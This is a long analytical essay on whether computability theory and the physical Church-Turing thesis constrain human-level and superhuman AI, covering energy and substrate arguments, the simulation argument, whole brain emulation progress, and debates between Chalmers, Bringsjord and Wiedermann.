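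But the lack of a guarantee does not mean the system will fail. What it learned from old examples may still apply to new ones, and it may be able to keep learning. Evolution and experience have also prepared people using a limited sample of the past. The argument therefore needs some reason why brains can cope with new situations and learned systems cannot.

Landgrebe and Smith suggest that much practical intelligence works unconsciously, and that no relevant training data could ever be available. The claim about data seems too strong, since a robot that practises a physical task produces its own. They also predict that machines will not cope with text sequences missing from their training material. Yet they acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to exclude material the models have already seen.

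### Energy and living tissue

Chirimuuta's objection concerns feasibility. Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

- People could feasibly implement some formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
- That description is rich enough to account for all the system's known capacities.

"Feasibly" here means using the resources that humans can reasonably be estimated to have, without assuming unrealistic new technology. Ordinary computers meet both conditions because engineers could build machines from different chemical components that did the same tasks, though somewhat less efficiently.

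According to Chirimuuta, the brain is not substrate independent. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its capacities. A model that included the chemistry might account for all of the brain's capacities, but would take too much computing power to run. Neurons have many kinds of chemical sensors, and Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to reproduce what these do without the original chemistry.

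Such details are likely to matter because evolution had to economise. Chirimuuta compares two ways of signalling with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position conveys one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm conveys four bits, but the code depends on how arms move and is harder to transfer to something else. Brains that used more of their physical properties could process more information with the same food. A brain whose functions carried over easily to other materials would have wasted much of this capacity, so Chirimuuta concludes that evolution is unlikely to have produced one. The human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses around 2 megawatts, about 120,000 times as much.

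This is a good argument that copying a brain's methods in silicon would be inefficient, but it doesn't show that doing so would be infeasible. Chirimuuta doesn't estimate how much energy it would take and suggests calculating this as future work. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post with a similar argument, says that computers with brain-like hardware can be 10,000 times more energy efficient than ordinary processors. If brains had the same advantage over digital computers, a digital equivalent would need 170 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the power the cluster uses. Such a brain would have needed too much food to evolve, but a company could easily supply it with electricity. One speaker on a panel at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) suggested that digital intelligence is probably a better form of intelligence that was too energy-intensive to evolve, so people had to create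 it.

Neuroscientists have also not settled how much of the chemistry a simulation would have to include. Chirimuuta acknowledges this and cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Some of the brain's complexity may also be there to compensate for unreliable parts, and a computer would not need to copy that complexity.

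The philosopher Paul Thagard made a related argument in 2022, which Chirimuuta cites as a forerunner. He argued that real-world information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material that uses it. He concludes that information processing depends on its material, so substrate independence is false as a general claim. Thagard admits that this is not a strict deduction, because "depends on" may not carry over from one premise to the next. The argument also leaves open whether the material affects what a system can do or only how much energy it uses.

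Thagard reports an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $50,000 an hour. Such a machine could not compete with ordinary workers on cost, but a government might still pay for one. Thagard adds that brain-like chips would use far less energy, and he does not conclude that AI is impossible.

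In addition, Chirimuuta rules out only "human-like" AI on digital hardware, meaning AI that has consciousness and understanding and approximates the brain's own methods. Chirimuuta allows that artificial neural networks may have, or may develop, an "alien" kind of intelligence. A system with that kind of intelligence could still be dangerous.

### Ability and experience

Most arguments about AI risk concern what a system might do. A program that breaks into a bank's computers does the same damage whether or not it has any experiences, so these arguments require only that machines can match human behaviour in the relevant respects. Other arguments depend on simulated people being conscious.

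The best-known example is the simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, with enormous computing power, and run detailed simulations of their ancestors. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach this stage, i the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and n the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as a real history, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

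f = pin / (pin + 1).

For example, if p and i are both 1% and n is a million, then p × i × n is 100 and f is about 99%. Bostrom expects n to be extremely large, so at least one of three things must be true: p is close to zero, i is close to zero, or f is close to one. If f is close to one, Bostrom argues, we should think we are almost certainly in a simulation.

The formula counts simulated people as having experiences. If they have none, f is zero however many simulations there are, and anyone who is conscious can rule out being simulated. Bostrom therefore assumes a form of substrate independence that applies to consciousness. The argument works if a computer has experiences when it replicates the brain's computational processes in fine detail, such as at the level of individual synapses. This assumption doesn't imply that everything that behaves like a person is conscious. For example,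 a giant table of replies could match someone's half of a conversation without replicating the processes in their brain.

The argument also depends on how much computation a simulation requires. Bostrom estimates that simulating a brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42. Even at 10^17 operations a second per brain, such a computer could run 10^25 minds at once. But simulating every atom in a brain would take about 10^41 updates per simulated second, so the same computer could run only about ten brains at normal speed.

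Claims about the welfare of vast numbers of digital minds depend on the same two assumptions. Bostrom mentions the suffering of simulated people as a possible reason for advanced civilisations to ban ancestor simulations, but simulated people can suffer only if they have experiences. People often take it for granted that they would. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* says its author had basically assumed some version of computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, "like most rationalists I know".

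Rapaport argues that simulated cognition can be real cognition, because cognition consists of processing information. On this view, cognition is more like a simulated calculator, which really does add, than a simulated storm, which does not make anything wet. Even if Rapaport is right about reasoning and language, pain might be more like wetness, so that simulating it would not produce it. The physical Church-Turing thesis cannot settle this, because two people could agree on everything a simulation would do and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

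## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating its parts in software, would be the most literal way to make a computer do what a brain does. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish this from ordinary simulation, which only has to match a system's outward results. An emulation must also match the internal causes that produce those results.

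*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

### Chalmers's argument

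Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from emulation to human-level AI in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using their capacity to emulate a brain. He defines a machine as any complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not require an emulation to be conscious.

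Chalmers derives the second premise from the claims that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely and that doing this is enough to emulate any machine. Together, these claims amount to the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. Chalmers adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no obvious limit.

As in the argument from physics, the bold form supports only the claim that a suitable program exists. People must still make the necessary measurements and pay for the computer. A deadline several centuries away makes the cost less of a problem, but it would not help if physics forbids one of the measurements.

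The bold form is also stronger than the argument requires. Chalmers requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, so a noncomputable process would matter only if it affected those patterns. Chalmers replies that even then, engineers might build machines that use the same process.

### The roadmap's assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom call the physical Church-Turing thesis the basis for brain emulation. They state it in its modest form, treating brain activity as a function that the brain computes, and warn that the thesis does not show that the computation is feasible. Their own list of computational assumptions is more careful:

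- Computability: a Turing machine can compute brain activity, or else whatever it cannot compute makes no difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: modellers need to understand the brain's components and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole.
- Scale separation: at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can ignore the finer details and still behave correctly.
- Component tractability: scientists can understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them accurately.
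- Simulation tractability: people can build a computer that can run the simulation.

Only the first assumption concerns computability in principle, and it is much weaker than the bold form. It applies only to brains, and it allows brain activity to be uncomputable, provided that "the uncomputable aspects have no functionally relevant effects on actual behaviour".

Suppose no program could print all the digits of a voltage in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in electrical recordings from brain tissue at tens of microvolts. A 16-bit number can divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, so the rounding error would be far smaller than the noise. If neurons cannot respond to differences that small, the remaining digits have no effect on behaviour. This reasoning would not apply if an uncomputable process affected which theorems a mathematician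 could prove.

*Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) questions non-organicism. Shores compares emulation to modelling a swarm of gnats: a programmer describes how one gnat responds to others, runs thousands of copies, and expects the swarm's motion to emerge. But Todd Feinberg holds that the brain's layers work together without any of them emerging above the rest. If so, Shores suggests, modellers might have to understand the higher levels of organisation before they could reproduce them. This objection seems weak, because a simulation of every neuron and every interaction would also include the layers working together. The objection would succeed only if the brain as a whole influenced its neurons in a way not captured by the interactions between its parts.

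### Scale separation and the eleven levels

The amount of computation an emulation would need depends largely on scale separation, meaning whether one can predict large-scale behavior without simulating small-scale detail. In a laser, atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field, but physicists can predict how the different patterns of laser light grow and fade without tracking the atoms. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small-scale motion keeps affecting large-scale motion, so an accurate prediction requires simulating the small scale too.

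Brains could resemble either. Experimenters have changed an animal's response to a sensation by stimulating a single neuron, so very small disturbances can affect behaviour. This does not show that a model must follow every molecule inside the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that modellers might be able to replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for how it changes signals, or replace individual molecules with average concentrations.

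They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. The bold form could still be true, because it sets no limit on time.

The roadmap adapts a scale of possible levels that workshop participant John Fiala proposed. Each level from 5 to 10 includes the details of the level above it in the table.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
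| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | How proteins join into complexes |
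| 9 | Where those complexes are inside each cell |
| 10 | Positions and random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models further down the table need far more computing power but less understanding of what the brain is doing. For example, scientists understand the mechanics of molecules fairly well, but not the computations of a whole brain region.

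In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a model at level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. The participants agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require scans at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. This was expert opinion from 2007, and neuroscientists still do not know which details a faithful emulation needs.

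Level 11 might require an impossible amount of computation, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that the main obstacle may instead be "fundamental quantum limitations on scanning". A quantum computer could help with the calculations but would not let anyone read an unknown quantum state from a living brain. The levels the workshop preferred avoid this problem because they depend on ordinary measurable quantities, such as the number of ion channels in a membrane.

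### Worms, flies and mice

In 2026, emulation is still at the stage of small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some simple behaviours in a simulated body. Scientists have several complete maps of the worm's wiring, but they have recorded only about half of its neurons at once. No experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing brain models on ten dimensions and found that none did well on all of them.

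The most detailed whole-brain work with a larger animal is on the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of about 140,000 fly neurons from a wiring map. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the team gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection's strength by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant. Even this very simple model, at roughly level 4, recovered some of the circuitry behind feeding and grooming.

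Eon Systems then connected the model to a virtual body that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), simulated tastes and dust activate sensory neurons in the brain model. A few of the model's output neurons then control speed, turning, grooming and feeding, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The company chose by hand which neurons control which movements. Vision barely affects the behaviour, and the model mostly leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

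Viral posts described the result as a fly "upload". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected to these claims and called for agreed tests of success. Eon Systems itself says the work does not prove that a wiring map is enough to recover everything a fly does.

A more complete map followed in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm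 game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of vision.

Work on mice is much further from emulation. The largest detailed wiring map that Zanichelli and colleagues report covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Projects under way in 2025 aimed to map ten cubic millimetres. Recent fish projects cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping all 70 million mouse neurons would cost $7 billion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a similar 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for manual proofreading alone, though AI has since made proofreading much cheaper.

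Researchers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain, but with highly simplified neurons and without a map of any person's brain. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

### Evidence about computability

The fly results are modest evidence for scale separation. The model leaves out nearly all of a neuron's chemistry and still predicts which neurons take part in feeding, so the omitted chemistry cannot be essential to every part of that behaviour. But it might be essential for learning, which the model does not simulate.

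Fly brain models are weak evidence that brains are computable. A lookup table can reproduce any finite set of recordings, so a good match to past data cannot settle the question. Predicting how a brain responds to new interventions is a better test, which Zanichelli and colleagues recommend. Even a perfect emulation of a fly brain would not rule out a noncomputable process that contributed only to human mathematical reasoning. Behaviour produced by software trained to control the body is not evidence about the brain model.

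Failure is also hard to interpret. Sandberg and Bostrom say that repeated failures of emulation that nobody could otherwise explain would be some evidence that brains perform hypercomputation. At present, failure has plenty of ordinary explanations. A wiring map does not give the exact strength of each synapse, how long signals take to cross it or the electrical properties of each neuron, and scientists rarely have a map and recordings from the same animal. Until they can fill these gaps, a model's failure is almost no evidence about whether brains are computable.

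### Emulation in the four cases

If the brain is noncomputable, an ordinary computer cannot emulate it unless the escape clause applies. The giant table of replies would not count as an emulation, because it would not reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour. Noncomputability is therefore a greater problem for emulation than for AI in general, which can use any method that works.

In the quantum-speed-up case, emulating a brain would require a quantum computer. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the proposal that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, store quantum information. If the brain's neurons contained 10^16 microtubules with one qubit each, a classical description could require 2^(10^16) numbers. If the quantum computation stayed within each neuron, the emulation would need about 10^11 connected quantum computers of 130,000 qubits each. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very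 unlikely that emulation requires quantum computation.

A quantum emulation might also be harder to copy than ordinary software. Its owners could start many copies from the same known description. But if an emulation then stored new memories as unknown quantum states, the no-cloning theorem could prevent them from copying it with those memories.

The roadmap distinguishes an emulation that has the normal human range of behaviour and learning from one that resembles a particular person more than anyone else. Unreadable quantum states in the brain could prevent the second kind without preventing the first. But they may not matter much even for emulating a particular person. People have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity, and Sandberg and Bostrom take this as evidence that a scan need not capture the activity itself. This suggests that lasting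 structures, which are easier to scan, hold much of what makes someone who they are.

In the fine-detail case, the computability assumption holds but scale separation or simulation tractability fails. If emulating a brain requires a model at level 10, emulation could be infeasible within any practical planning horizon, though AI of a different design might still be feasible.

### Which risk claims need emulation

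Some predictions are specifically about emulated people. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing the economist Robin Hanson, say that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. A company could train one emulated worker and then run thousands of copies. This requires emulations that can do human jobs and are cheap enough to compete with other workers. If emulation is impossible, the prediction fails for human minds, but a trained AI system that could do the same job would be just as easy to copy.

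Speed is a further requirement. Chalmers doubts that emulation alone would produce intelligence beyond the human level, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But emulated researchers running on faster hardware, or working in large groups, could help develop more intelligent systems sooner. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulation would experience a year in less than nine hours.

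An emulation running a thousand times faster than a living brain would also need about a thousand times as much computation per second as one running at the brain's speed, and its processors would have to be close together. The fastest nerve signals take about a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. With a thousandfold speed-up, signals would have to cross the emulation's hardware in about a microsecond, so its processors could be at most 300 metres apart. Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations might run more slowly than living brains if computing power is scarce, so emulation could be feasible long before fast emulation is.

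Any AI system able to do research on faster computers would be enough to start a "speed explosion", whether or not it is an emulation. In a version that Chalmers quotes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience it. If AI systems do the research and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and no number of doublings takes more than four years in total. Physical limits would end the process at some point, and faster thinking might not shorten the time needed to build new chips.

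Some people hope that emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the proposal that emulations could provide large amounts of trusted human thinking while people develop superintelligence. If the plan is to copy someone because others trust them, the copy must share that person's judgement and values, so the plan could fail if these depend on states that can't be copied. The emulations must also be ready in time to help, which looks doubtful if human emulation is decades away.

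One danger is specific to emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that if computers become powerful enough well before scanning is good enough, a breakthrough in scanning could lead quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people, leaving society little time to prepare. This could happen only if the computers then available could run emulations of human brains.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a different argument about copying, based on the digital models people already build. Such a model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many copies with identical weights can learn from different data, compute how their weights should change, and average the changes. Every copy then benefits from what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge through speech, writing or demonstration, which is far slower.

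This argument does not depend on whole brain emulation or any form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. A digital model's weights are already bits, and a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each is a two-terabyte file that anyone with access can copy exactly. This would be true in all four cases. If human brains depended on quantum states that can't be copied, the difference Hinton describes between people and digital models would be even greater.

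## Whether machines can match and exceed human ability

Two well-known arguments for superhuman AI do not depend on brain emulation. One starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without an engineer. The other starts from people's ability to design machines, an ability that a sufficiently capable machine would share. Neither relies much on the physical Church-Turing thesis, but several critics have used the theory of computation to argue that machines can never match people, or can never surpass them.

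### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's evolutionary argument has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. Evolution has no understanding or foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to get the same result much faster. To make clear that the argument assumes no supernatural help or extraordinary luck, Chalmers adds that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

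The general version of the argument doesn't depend on any form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, because neither premise is about computers. Humans are proof that physics allows intelligent systems, and engineers may use any physical process that evolution used. If neurons relied on a process that no Turing machine can simulate, the argument would still support the possibility of AI, though the machine might have to contain that process. The argument does depend on the engineering claim that people can reproduce whatever makes evolved beings intelligent.

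Showing that ordinary computers can match human ability requires further assumptions. Suppose researchers breed programs by keeping those that do best on a range of tasks and making altered copies of them. This method can find only programs, so it will reach human-level ability only if some program has that ability, is small and fast enough to run, and turns up in a search that people have the resources to carry out. The bold form of the thesis does not guarantee these conditions, because it sets no limit on the resources required. The conditions could also hold if the bold form were false.

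Most objections to the evolutionary argument concern luck and complexity. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of those rare planets. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that intelligence also evolved separately in animals such as octopuses. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's article, they conclude that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet.

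The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that evolution may have needed more complexity than people can reproduce. Chalmers answered that engineers need only a process similar in the relevant ways, which could take a quite different route. Still, because of these doubts, he ranked the argument from evolution behind the argument from brain emulation. That order looks wrong in 2026, because emulating a human brain is probably decades away, while machine learning has advanced much further. Like evolution, machine learning improves a system according to its results and doesn't require a theory of how the system works.

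### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones again. Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

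1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades, and each premise applies only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate effort prevents the development. The step to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, but machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

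The step to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 22%. According to Awret's summary, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander thinks returns may diminish in this way.

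The last two premises concern whether better designs exist and how hard they are to find, so they do not require a computer to simulate a brain. If the modest form is true, no machine in the series could compute a function that Turing machines cannot. This limit would prevent AI++ only if a machine had to perform hypercomputation to be far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not assume intelligence is a single quantity. It assumes that one ability, such as programming, improves itself, and that another ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises with it. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure the abilities separately.

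### Bringsjord's arguments from computability

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord replied to Chalmers that an intelligence explosion starting from ordinary AI could never reach AI++. With its unstated assumption included, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first human-level AI will be a Turing-level machine, meaning one that computes only what Turing machines can.
2. A Turing-level machine cannot create a super-Turing machine, meaning one that performs hypercomputation.
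3. Therefore, every later machine in the series will be Turing-level.
4. AI++ would have to be super-Turing.
5. Therefore, the series will never reach AI++.

Step 2 is correct if "create" means "write a program for". Suppose an ordinary program A wrote a program B that solved the halting problem. A single ordinary program could then run A to obtain B, then use B to answer any halting question, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to any number of generations.

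One of Chalmers's four replies to Bringsjord is that intelligence is not the same as computational class, so step 4 has no support. If people are Turing-level, so are mice and apes, and the whole difference in intelligence between a mouse and Einstein lies within that class. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any person is near the top of it. This reply is enough to defeat the argument, because AI++ is defined by how far it exceeds human ability, not by which functions it can compute.

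Chalmers also replies that a machine can create things without writing programs. The theory of computation rules out creating a super-Turing machine only for a system that relies on its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains noncomputable processes, an AI could observe and manipulate them. It could use Turing-computable instructions to have a laboratory robot assemble a device that might not itself be Turing-computable. In a universe that allowed it, a digital robot could obtain digits that no program could print just by measuring Ord's mineral rod.

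Mind Matters (2024) makes a related argument about partial halting detectors, programs that answer some halting questions but not all. It argues that an AI system cannot build a slightly better detector than the one it has, so an intelligence explosion won't happen. But the halting proof provides a way to build one. If a detector that never gives a wrong answer replaces H in that proof, the resulting program D does the opposite of what the detector predicts, or runs forever if the detector gives no answer.

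When D receives its own text, either answer would be wrong, so the detector gives none and D runs forever. Adding this fact, which the detector could not determine, produces a better detector that still makes no mistakes, and a program can repeat this any number of times. The improvements are tiny and never lead to a complete halting detector, but they show that the claimed barrier does not exist.

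### Whether people are super-Turing

Bringsjord's other argument is that people are more powerful than Turing machines and AI is not, so AI can never match people. He developed it with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. They suppose that both premises are true and that the process of creating AI is itself Turing-computable. One model of such a person is the infinite-time Turing machine, which can complete infinitely many steps and then continue. These suppositions are consistent, and they conclude that Chalmers's first premise is not certain.

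That conclusion is correct but weak, since a supposition can be consistent and still very unlikely, such as that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The chapter also makes the stronger claim that the premise is open to reasonable doubt. Supporting that claim would require some evidence that people are super-Turing. Even with such evidence, some program could match a person's behaviour over a finite lifetime, so the obstacle to AI would have to be that program's size, its speed or the difficulty of finding it.

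Chalmers replies that there is little reason to place people above the Turing level. Bringsjord's response to Chalmers contains no argument for placing them there, and Chalmers thinks the Gödel-based arguments that Bringsjord uses elsewhere fail. *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (Bringsjord, 2009) offers what it calls empirical evidence. Descartes predicted that no machine would use language as people do or act sensibly in every situation in life, and by 2009 no machine had done either. Bringsjord adds that mathematicians reason about functions that no Turing machine can compute.

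The failure of machines in 2009 was not good evidence of hypercomputation, because those machines might have had inadequate programs. Language models have since made the prediction about language look much less secure. Mathematicians can reason about a function without computing it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem takes a few sentences, and a computer can check it. Someone who understands the proof still can't tell whether an arbitrary program will halt.

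*Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind* (Muraleedharan, 2022) overlooks a similar distinction. It argues that a mathematician knows a Turing machine's tape is infinite, whereas the machine could never confirm this by scanning the tape. But the mathematician knows this from the definition, not from scanning the tape, and a program given the definition could draw the same conclusion.

### How a false thesis could raise the ceiling

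In his remaining reply, Chalmers grants that people are super-Turing. If they are also natural systems, some natural process must make this possible, and engineers might be able to build that process into a machine. Bringsjord assumes that the resources for creating AI are limited to the Turing level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this if people exceed that level, since human engineers are among those resources.

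If the modest form of the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no machine will ever answer every halting question. If it is false because brains contain a usable noncomputable process, a machine with the same process might exceed limits that apply to every digital computer. Engineers could also build a larger version of the process, since they would not have to fit it into a skull or power it with food.

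A halting oracle, for example, could find a 256-bit encryption key in 256 questions, if a program can recognise the right key. To find the first bit, a user would write a program that tries every key beginning with 0, stops if one works and otherwise runs forever, then ask the oracle whether the program ever stops. Similar questions would reveal the other bits. A digital computer trying keys one by one might need 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77.

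If the brain relies on a noncomputable process, human-level AI could take longer, because engineers would need new hardware, but the eventual machines could also be more powerful. The process would keep people permanently ahead only if engineers could never reproduce it. They might be unable to if, for instance, it worked only in living tissue.

The assumption would be easier to defend if part of the mind were not physical. Mind Matters holds that the human mind has a transcendent origin. Chalmers accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if nonphysical processes affect behaviour and nobody can emulate or create them, although he sees little evidence for this. Accepting that the mind is partly nonphysical means rejecting not only the physical Church-Turing thesis but also the premise that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically.

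Quantum computers can compute only the functions that Turing machines can. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, use this to argue that quantum technology will not lead to superintelligence. But superintelligence may not require hypercomputation, and an exponential speed-up on useful problems could still help an AI system. Their better reason for doubt is that nobody has shown that general intelligence depends on quantum effects.

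### Wiedermann's barrier

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued in 2012 that computability theory sets a barrier to superintelligence, even though cognitive systems can be more powerful than Turing machines. The argument has five steps:

1. At any one time, a cognitive system is a finite machine that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs.
2. Over generations, the system can change in ways that no program determines. An endless sequence of finite machines, each passing some of its states to the next, represents this evolution.
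3. Such sequences have the same power as interactive Turing machines with advice, which can solve the halting problem.
4. Human-level intelligence has an upper limit at a level of difficulty called Σ₂, which lies above the halting problem.
5. Some problems at this level grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, so no exponential growth in computing power will carry machines past it.

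The first step is reasonable. Wiedermann cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can represent at most about 10^31 bits. This allows an enormous but finite number of configurations, so a Turing machine could in principle imitate any one machine in the sequence.

The extra power comes entirely from the endless sequence and the advice. Advice is a string that the machine receives from outside, and it may depend on how many symbols the machine has read but not on which symbols they were. For programs of a given length, the string can describe the program that runs longest before halting. The machine runs this program alongside the one being tested. If the longest-running program halts first, the other will never halt. The 41-bit number used to decide 2.2 trillion halting questions was much the same kind of advice.

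The model permits noncomputable advice, but it does not show that evolution, culture or anything else supplies the right advice. An endless sequence of random changes would also be noncomputable, with probability one, and would be useless for solving the halting problem. An earlier survey, Wiedermann's *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?*, acknowledges that all the machines it describes as exceeding Turing machines rely heavily on external noncomputational elements. The third step therefore shows that certain infinite mathematical objects are super-Turing, but not that people are.

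The fourth step is an unproved thesis. Σ₂ contains questions of the form "Is there an x such that R(x, y) is true for every y?", where R is a condition that a program can check for any given x and y. One such question is whether a given program halts on only finitely many inputs. Wiedermann's support for placing the human limit at Σ₂ includes a suggestion by Penrose and several abstract models of never-ending computation.

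In one of these models, a machine may change its answer a finite number of times. To decide whether a program halts, it first answers "runs forever" and switches to "halts" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, but someone waiting for the result can never be sure that "runs forever" is final, so this ability doesn't help people who need an answer by a particular date.

The last step does not follow even if the fourth is true. If human intelligence has an upper limit, people could still be far below it. The speed of light limits both runners and cars, but cars are still faster. Wiedermann reaches the negative conclusion by treating superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that people cannot solve even in principle. An idealised person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, so by this standard a program that did a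 million years of human reasoning in an afternoon would not count as superintelligent. Wiedermann himself expects future machines to solve problems much faster and more reliably than people, which is all that most arguments about AI risk assume.

### Evidence from existing machines

Once a program on ordinary digital hardware performs a task, we know that a program can perform it, whatever is true of physics or brains. In 2012 this kind of evidence seemed to favour the sceptics. Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine at conversation. They added that no computer could write a program for an arbitrary function on whole numbers from a mathematical description of it, even if the function was simple enough for an introductory class.

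Language models now routinely write introductory programs. Even Muraleedharan, who denies that a Turing machine can simulate the mind, accepts that computers can beat people at chess and Go and AI systems can recognise images and write poems.

Bringsjord and his co-authors anticipated results of this kind and objected that such machines are merely fast processors. They point out that an algorithm for perfect chess has long been known, and that running it on faster hardware would not make anyone ultraintelligent. But there are more than 10^40 possible chess positions, so real chess programs cannot win by examining them all. Arguments about AI risk also depend more on what a machine can do than on how impressive its method is.

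Mathematics may seem a harder case, because people who think the mind is noncomputable often appeal to mathematical insight. But proving a theorem does not require hypercomputation, even if the theorem covers infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, is a good example. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n greater than 1 satisfies

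σ(n) < Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A program could check each n in turn and stop at the first failure. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that this program never halts.

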